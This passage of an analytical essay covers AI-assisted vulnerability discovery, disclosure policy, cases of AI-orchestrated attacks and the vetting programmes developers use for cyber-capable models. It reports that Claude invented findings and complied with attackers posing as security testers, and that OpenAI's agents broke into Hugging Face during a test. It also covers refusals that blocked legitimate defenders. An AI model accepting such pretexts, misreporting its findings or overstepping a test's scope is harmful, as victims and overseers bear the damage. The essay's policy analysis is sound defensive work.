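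For the same reason, the test could not reveal serious flaws that the model had rated as minor. Those would have gone to the back of the queue, where contractors were unlikely to see them. To find them, somebody would have to review a random sample of low-rated candidates. The test also did not measure which flaws the model missed or whether maintainers would have agreed with the contractors. Maintainers know better than anyone how people use their software, and when they disagree with Anthropic about severity, Anthropic generally accepts their view.

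Mistaken severity ratings will matter more from January 2027. Anthropic will then give maintainers 30 days before it publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw and 45 days before it publishes a less severe one. A high-severity flaw mislabelled as medium would stay secret, and possibly unfixed, for 15 days longer.

### What an unchecked report costs

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have received both very bad and very good AI-assisted reports. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person team reviewed each report, and each of them spent between half an hour and three hours on it. At those rates, 20 reports take at least 30 hours to review and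 contain about one real flaw. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, which had given people a reason to submit junk.

By May, Stenberg was much more positive. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), he described a high volume of good reports from researchers who now used AI well. AI tools had also led to the discovery of probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities in curl. The project also uses AI to review proposed code changes, alongside its human reviewers.

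Human validation adds more when more of the incoming reports are invalid. In early 2025, a perfect reviewer would have stopped about 19 of every 20 reports sent to curl. The firms that review Anthropic's findings stop about one in 17. If they spent a day on each finding (an invented figure), they would need more than three weeks of work to spare maintainers one false alarm. They may also be more likely to miss a false report, because people overlook what they rarely see. As models improve, deciding whether a bug is real therefore becomes less valuable, and work on duplicates and severity makes up more of what a reviewer adds.

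Validation also doesn't reduce the work that true reports create. A maintainer can close a false report after an hour, but she has to fix a real flaw, test the fix and get it to users. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond. Maintainers also get reports from other people with access to capable models. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes a growing volume of AI-generated reports from people who may just forward whatever the model produced.

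Anthropic's policy is to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings, and to attach a suggested patch where it can. These measures probably help an overworked maintainer more than a second opinion on whether the bug exists.

### Where other companies put the person

Google's process for Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, follows much the same order as Anthropic's reviewed route. Google said in August 2025 that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that an expert checked each flaw before Google reported it.

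XBOW, whose autonomous testing system reached the top of a leaderboard on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, relies more on software. XBOW says that "validator" agents make sure results are accurate before the system reports them. During that 2025 campaign, its staff also read the reports before submitting them, because HackerOne's rules on automated tools required it. The ranking shows that companies accepted many of XBOW's reports, but it doesn't show what share of the reports were wrong, or whether the validators or the staff were responsible for the system's success.

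OpenAI's security agent, announced as Aardvark in October 2025, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox and then proposes a patch. A person reviews the patch before it goes into the code. The reviewer usually works for the organisation that owns the code and chose to install the agent, so false alarms take up that organisation's own time. When a company scans other people's software, the owners of that software have to deal with the false alarms unless the company checks the findings itself.

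All three systems sensibly automate reproduction, because software can rerun an exploit more cheaply and consistently than a person can. Automated validators are less trustworthy if they share evidence or blind spots with the agent that found the flaw. Zhao and colleagues partly avoided this problem by building a separate checker that did not use the first agent's reasoning.

### Evidence that misleads the agent

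An agent can also go wrong because the target misleads it. Defenders sometimes plant false information to confuse intruders. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a practice shopping website in 450 runs. In half of the runs, the researchers altered some of the website's responses before the agent saw them. The flaws were still there, and the agent could still find other evidence of them.

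The researchers counted how often an agent obtained real evidence of the flaw and ended with a report that the evidence supported:

| Flaw to verify | Honest responses | Misleading responses |
|---|---|---|
| One user can see another's shopping basket | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| A login token contains sensitive data | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| The website passes unsafe input to its database | 44.0% | 0% |

On the database flaw, all five models' scores fell to zero. The models took a median of 14 more actions than in the matching honest runs and repeated earlier attempts nine more times. Doubling the time limit in a smaller follow-up made little difference. A large number of logged actions therefore does not show that an agent is verifying anything.

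The drop for the shopping basket was small, and one model did slightly better with misleading responses than with honest ones, so that result may be mostly noise. The agents could also make at most 40 or 70 tool calls per run, and Chen and colleagues note that larger budgets might change the results. But even with honest responses, the agents produced a well-supported report less than half the time on two of the three flaws.

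These failures were mostly real flaws that the agent failed to confirm. Human validation would not have caught them, because reviewers check only the claims an agent makes. The clinics could read an accurate report and wrongly conclude that everything it left out was safe. The problem is smaller in Anthropic's programme than on live networks, where defenders may have planted decoys and forgotten to tell the testers. In Anthropic's programme, the models read a project's source code and run their own copy, which nobody has set up to deceive them.

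### Flaws in the queue

While a finding waits for review, the flaw stays unpatched on every machine that runs the software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the bottleneck is a shortage of people to validate findings. The firms reviewed about 4,500 findings between 22 May and 2 November, or 27 a day. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 31,590 candidates would take more than three years, even if the models found nothing new. Many of those candidates are surely duplicates or trivial, and Anthropic has already sent some straight to maintainers, but some are probably serious.

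Reporting is also delayed after review. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone to maintainers through the reviewed route. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because of limited capacity.

The low number of patches is harder to interpret. SecurityWeek quoted Anthropic as saying, in response to the May figures, that it was probably undercounting patches because some projects fix flaws without announcing it, but also that its reports were adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem". Anthropic had also sent more than two-thirds of the reports after 22 May, so many were still recent.

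Keeping flaws secret was a reasonable risk when few people could find them. If there is a 5% chance each month that a criminal finds the same bug (again an invented figure), the risk is about 14% over 90 days, compared with 5% over 30 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different parties are finding the same bugs more often as models improve, and says this is why Anthropic cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 or 45.

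Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, is moving in the same direction more slowly. It currently publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, and will shorten this to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that companies objected to an immediate cut. Some flaws would become public before the companies had learned to fix them faster. Companies might also fix a bug with a deadline before a more serious one that had none, or decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying.

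Anthropic's policy gives less serious flaws more time, but Project Zero treats all the flaws it reports alike, because severity affects the damage a flaw can do and not the chance that an attacker will find it. Both approaches have merit. A maintainer who cannot fix everything in 30 days needs to know what to fix first, even if attackers are just as likely to find the minor flaws.

They also disagree about what to do after a patch appears. Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day wait, because attackers can now use AI to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. If Silvanovich is right, the 30-day wait mainly keeps the details from defenders who might have used them.

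Neither deadline limits how long a finding can wait for validation, because both start when the maintainer receives the report. A flaw could wait in Anthropic's queue for a year and still get the full 30 days afterwards. The new deadlines also do not apply to findings no human has reviewed. Human review therefore filters out mistakes and allows the countdown to publication to begin, so a shortage of reviewers delays both.

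Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines either. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten undisclosed findings past the 90-day limit and 168 more that would soon reach it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, the company that sorted the React2Shell exploits. In November, Anthropic confirmed that some high- and critical-severity findings were overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days. A deadline that passes without consequence puts little pressure on anyone to write a patch, though it is understandable that the company hesitated to publish serious flaws that nobody had fixed.

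The best way to shorten the queue is probably to let maintainers choose whether to receive unreviewed findings. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a free service that sends scan findings immediately, without human review, to projects that sign up. It is meant for important projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Their maintainers can discard false alarms quickly and may well prefer a few to a delay of months. Outside reviewers could then spend their time on projects that have one tired volunteer and no way to tell a good report from a bad one.

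### The exploit already exists

Even good validation comes too late to prevent an agent from writing an exploit or damaging a live system while testing the exploit. It also has no effect on criminals, because they don't submit their findings for validation.

Validation can add a little risk, since each reviewer who receives a working exploit could leak it or lose it to an intruder. A store of exploits for unpatched flaws would be a more valuable target than the passwords and keys that OpenAI's agents read in July. A validation programme should therefore keep each exploit on an isolated system, let reviewers run it there without taking a copy, and delete it when the work is done. If a simple crash can demonstrate a flaw, the finder may not need to write a full exploit.

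## Who should be allowed to approve exploit work?

Every check described so far depends on a reviewer who wants to avoid harming the target. A criminal can also review an agent's payloads and approve its actions, but he will refuse only those that might spoil the attack. If he reviews every harmful action and approves them all, his detection rate is zero despite 100% coverage.

The target's owner can therefore rely on an approval only if the owner or someone else can hold the approver to account. In the clinics' test, the tester answers to her employer, her employer answers to the clinics under a contract, and a court can punish both for going beyond it. If she approves a payload that copies real patients' records, she could lose her job and her employer could lose its client. An approver who answers to nobody may be just as careful, but the clinics could not know that beforehand and could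 do little afterwards if the approver turned out to be careless.

People who approve exploit work should answer to more than their own employer. The OpenAI staff who let a suspicious test run continue on 27 June answered to OpenAI. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two weeks later, did not know the test existed.

Accountability mainly affects an approver's motivation. It did little to improve the performance of the pilots Mosier studied, so an accountable approver still needs good evidence and enough time.

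### The decisions GTG-1002 kept

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

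Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. The operators kept four kinds of decision, and each resembles a check in an authorised test:

| Decision | What the operators did | Similar check in an authorised test |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to attack | Entered the target | Target confirmation |
| Whether to start exploiting flaws | Reviewed the AI's findings and approved, in 2 to 10 minutes | Execution approval |
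| Whether to go further with stolen credentials | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems | Approval at each new system |
| Which data to take and keep | Reviewed the AI's findings and approved, in 5 to 20 minutes | Final review of results |

The times come from two examples in which the AI worked for one to four hours and two to six hours. In both, the operators' share of the working time was at most about 14%.

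On paper, this looks like respectable oversight. A person decided before each major escalation, and the AI wrote up its findings for that person.

The operators' checks probably made the attack worse for the victims. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to validate everything. The same kind of validation that protects software maintainers from false alarms helped these attackers avoid wasted effort.

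Claude itself could have refused, but it complied after the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. Anthropic, which was outside the attackers' control, ended the campaign. Its monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, and over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

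### How much did the people do?

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers doubted the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports similar disagreement. The Stack quotes a complaint that Anthropic focused on what its AI could do for intruders and gave defenders little to use. It also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

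The percentages are best treated as rough. Anthropic inferred the AI's autonomy from the pattern of requests and their pace, which reached several operations a second. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so the estimate leaves out any planning or analysis the operators did elsewhere, and the true human share may be higher. Anthropic also sells Claude, and its report advises security teams to try AI for defence.

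The dispute matters much less for deciding who should approve exploit work than for predicting how many attacks a small group could run at once, because the victims would have been no safer if people had done half the work.

Two other cases show that AI-assisted attacks can happen with close human involvement or with none. Earlier in 2025, a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, with people "very much in the loop", according to Anthropic. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a framework that Google's threat researchers found on an exposed server. It used several AI models to write exploits and ran them with no human in the loop. The server also held victims' data, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Two months earlier, the same researchers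 had reported seeing no fully autonomous attacks of this kind. Requiring a person to approve each exploit would have changed neither case, because the first attacker would have given approval and the second would have ignored the rule.

### How developers vet their users

The maker of an AI model cannot ask an attacker's intended victims for consent, because it does not know who they are. It can try to find out who the user is, and give access to the model's most dangerous capabilities only to people it could later identify and cut off.

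Anthropic first limited access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, a small group that received Mythos Preview in April 2026. The group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, along with roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). A later expansion added utilities and healthcare providers, which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

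Glasswing fits the accountability argument well. Most partners were to scan their own systems, so the person approving the work would usually answer to the target's owner. The exception was open-source code, which partners could also scan but which often belongs to someone else.

Anthropic said at the time of the expansion that it could not release such a model widely without much stronger safeguards, which no developer had yet built as far as it knew. Its later answer was the split between Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the three tiers of vetting as of October 2026:

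| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

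An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must show one sign of professional standing, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and advertises its services. It must also supply a recent report, work order or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

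OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its lower tier, Blue, covers defensive work and is open to individuals who have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The higher tier, Red, covers penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply. Using GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red access and a further approval.

### What they watch and when they cut people off

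Anthropic normally requires users in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. By default, people must also be able to review what its automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. These customers may well be trustworthy, but Anthropic would have less data to examine if one of their accounts were misused.

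Anthropic and OpenAI can both withdraw access at their discretion. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. It can also remove users who serve customers without separate approval. Under OpenAI's published terms, giving false information is a serious breach of contract, and customers must immediately report any suspected misuse of their access.

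OpenAI's terms also require a customer to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI. The usual limit on liability doesn't apply. This gives a real company a strong reason to supervise its staff. It does less for the victim, who still has to discover the attack and find out who was responsible.

### Who speaks for the target?

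The published requirements mostly concern the tester and include very little about the target. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. This is the right condition, but a confirmation given at the time of application cannot prove that later tests are authorised.

Oddly, the list of evidence for testing firms does not include their clients' permission, even though these firms are paid to attack other people's systems. They may run only authorised tests, and they need a second approval before using Claude on clients' behalf. For that approval, Anthropic asks how the service works, what customers receive and which company officer signs off, but again does not ask for the clients' permission. The clinics' testing firm could therefore pass both reviews without Anthropic knowing about the clinics.

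Reviewing every contract would be slow, and a developer can't easily judge who owns a courthouse or a server. The developer could instead require the firm's harness to check the client's signed permission, as dos Santos proposes, and to keep the record for inspection. Until then, a vetted firm that mistypes an address can still target a system whose owner never gave permission.

A named tester at the firm can approve ordinary actions within the agreed scope. Irreversible actions should require approval from someone at the clinics, who will have to explain to patients what happened to their records. The developer can refuse to supply the model, but it cannot consent on the clinics' behalf.

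### Defenders who get refused

Vetting is necessary only because the default safeguards block a lot of legitimate work. In July, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse the log of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own hardware.

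In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who works for Cisco's security research group, Talos, says the switch delayed the response. He uses "safety penalty" for the time defenders lose to refusals, and argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that does not refuse them. In this case the delay was probably short, since the analysis took only hours. But Hugging Face had another model to switch to because hosting AI models is its business, and a chain of clinics would not have had one.

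Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. It said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, complained that no leading developer offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. She overstated this, because OpenAI had launched its cybersecurity programme in February and added more levels of identity verification in April, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. Still, a programme is little help to someone who first hears of it during an attack. Even Anthropic's current two-day target would be too slow for an investigation that has to finish the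 same day.

The developers have mostly responded by giving more defenders access. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme after the attack and encouraged other defenders to apply. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promised wider access and $35 million in credits for open-source security. The new tiers followed in October, and Defense Access explicitly covers incident response.

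Models can still refuse requests from approved users. Anthropic warns these users to expect some refusals while it refines its safeguards. OpenAI recommends its Blue tier for incident response and malware analysis, but its GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. A responder in that tier has to choose between a newer model that may refuse and an older one that is less likely to refuse.

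Both companies reserve exploit development for organisations, so independent researchers who find serious flaws can get help confirming them but are not eligible for the tier that covers building the exploit. The restriction is understandable, since an individual is easier to impersonate and has less to lose than a firm. But it also excludes some people who have been reporting flaws responsibly for years. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because neither company's programme description includes the number of genuine applicants rejected.

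### What vetting cannot stop

Vetting would have made GTG-1002's cover story harder to use. In 2025, the operators only had to claim they worked for a security firm. They would now have to produce evidence of such a firm to get Red Team Access. That should stop many casual criminals, but a patient, government-funded group would be harder to stop.

An intruder who steals a vetted user's account gains that user's access without being vetted, so both companies pay close attention to how people sign in. OpenAI's physical keys are much harder to steal remotely than passwords. In its Defense Access tier, Anthropic requires API keys to expire within seven days and will stop accepting them from 15 December. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound connections. Anthropic's software enforces some account settings, but the company has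 to take the applicant's word for others.

Downloadable models are a bigger gap, because their users never apply to anyone. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. The danger depends more on how good the best of these models are than on how many there are, since a weak model without safeguards is still weak. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that open models were "getting almost as good as frontier models". He has a commercial interest in saying so, because he sells protection against attacks, but Bianco also thinks that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning.

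If open models are a few months behind, restricting the best closed models gives defenders a few months' head start. The benefit depends on how many flaws they fix in that time, and maintainers are known to have patched only a small share of those Anthropic has reported. The framework on the exposed server also used both leading commercial models and locally run ones, so closing its commercial accounts might not have stopped it.

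Vetted users also make mistakes. OpenAI had switched off its own production classifiers for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and any vetting programme would have let it use its own models. Vetting can establish who someone is and give some idea of their intentions, but it can't stop a well-meaning expert from connecting a test to the wrong network.

### Has vetting reduced misuse?

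The closest thing to evidence is a report Anthropic published in September 2026 on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, only one case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and that was a case of distillation (training another model on Claude's output).

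This result would probably be much the same whether or not vetting worked, because the period includes about four months before Anthropic announced its first Mythos model, and very few people had access to one for the rest of it. Anyone can use Fable, so the absence of Fable cases is not evidence for vetting. If a safeguard explains that absence, it is the classifiers. The report also covers only operations that Anthropic detected, and a skilled user of a stronger model may be harder to catch.

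The report also does not suggest that attackers needed the restricted models. CyberScoop describes two of the report's cases, a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and an exploit-writing operation run by Chinese undergraduates. Restricting the most capable models may prevent worse attacks than these, but serious attacks are still possible.

Account bans also do not show whether vetting works. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had linked to malicious cyber activity over about a year. This is evidence that monitoring finds misuse, but most of that year came before the current programmes. Judging vetting would require comparing the rates of confirmed misuse among vetted users and similar unvetted users. Even that comparison would miss attackers who gave up on Claude and downloaded another model.

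Developers could publish how many organisations they have approved, how many they have removed and why. They could also have trusted outsiders submit false applications and count how many get through, as airports do to test baggage screeners. OpenAI sensibly admits that it does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse, but a customer or regulator would learn more from how many false applications it caught.
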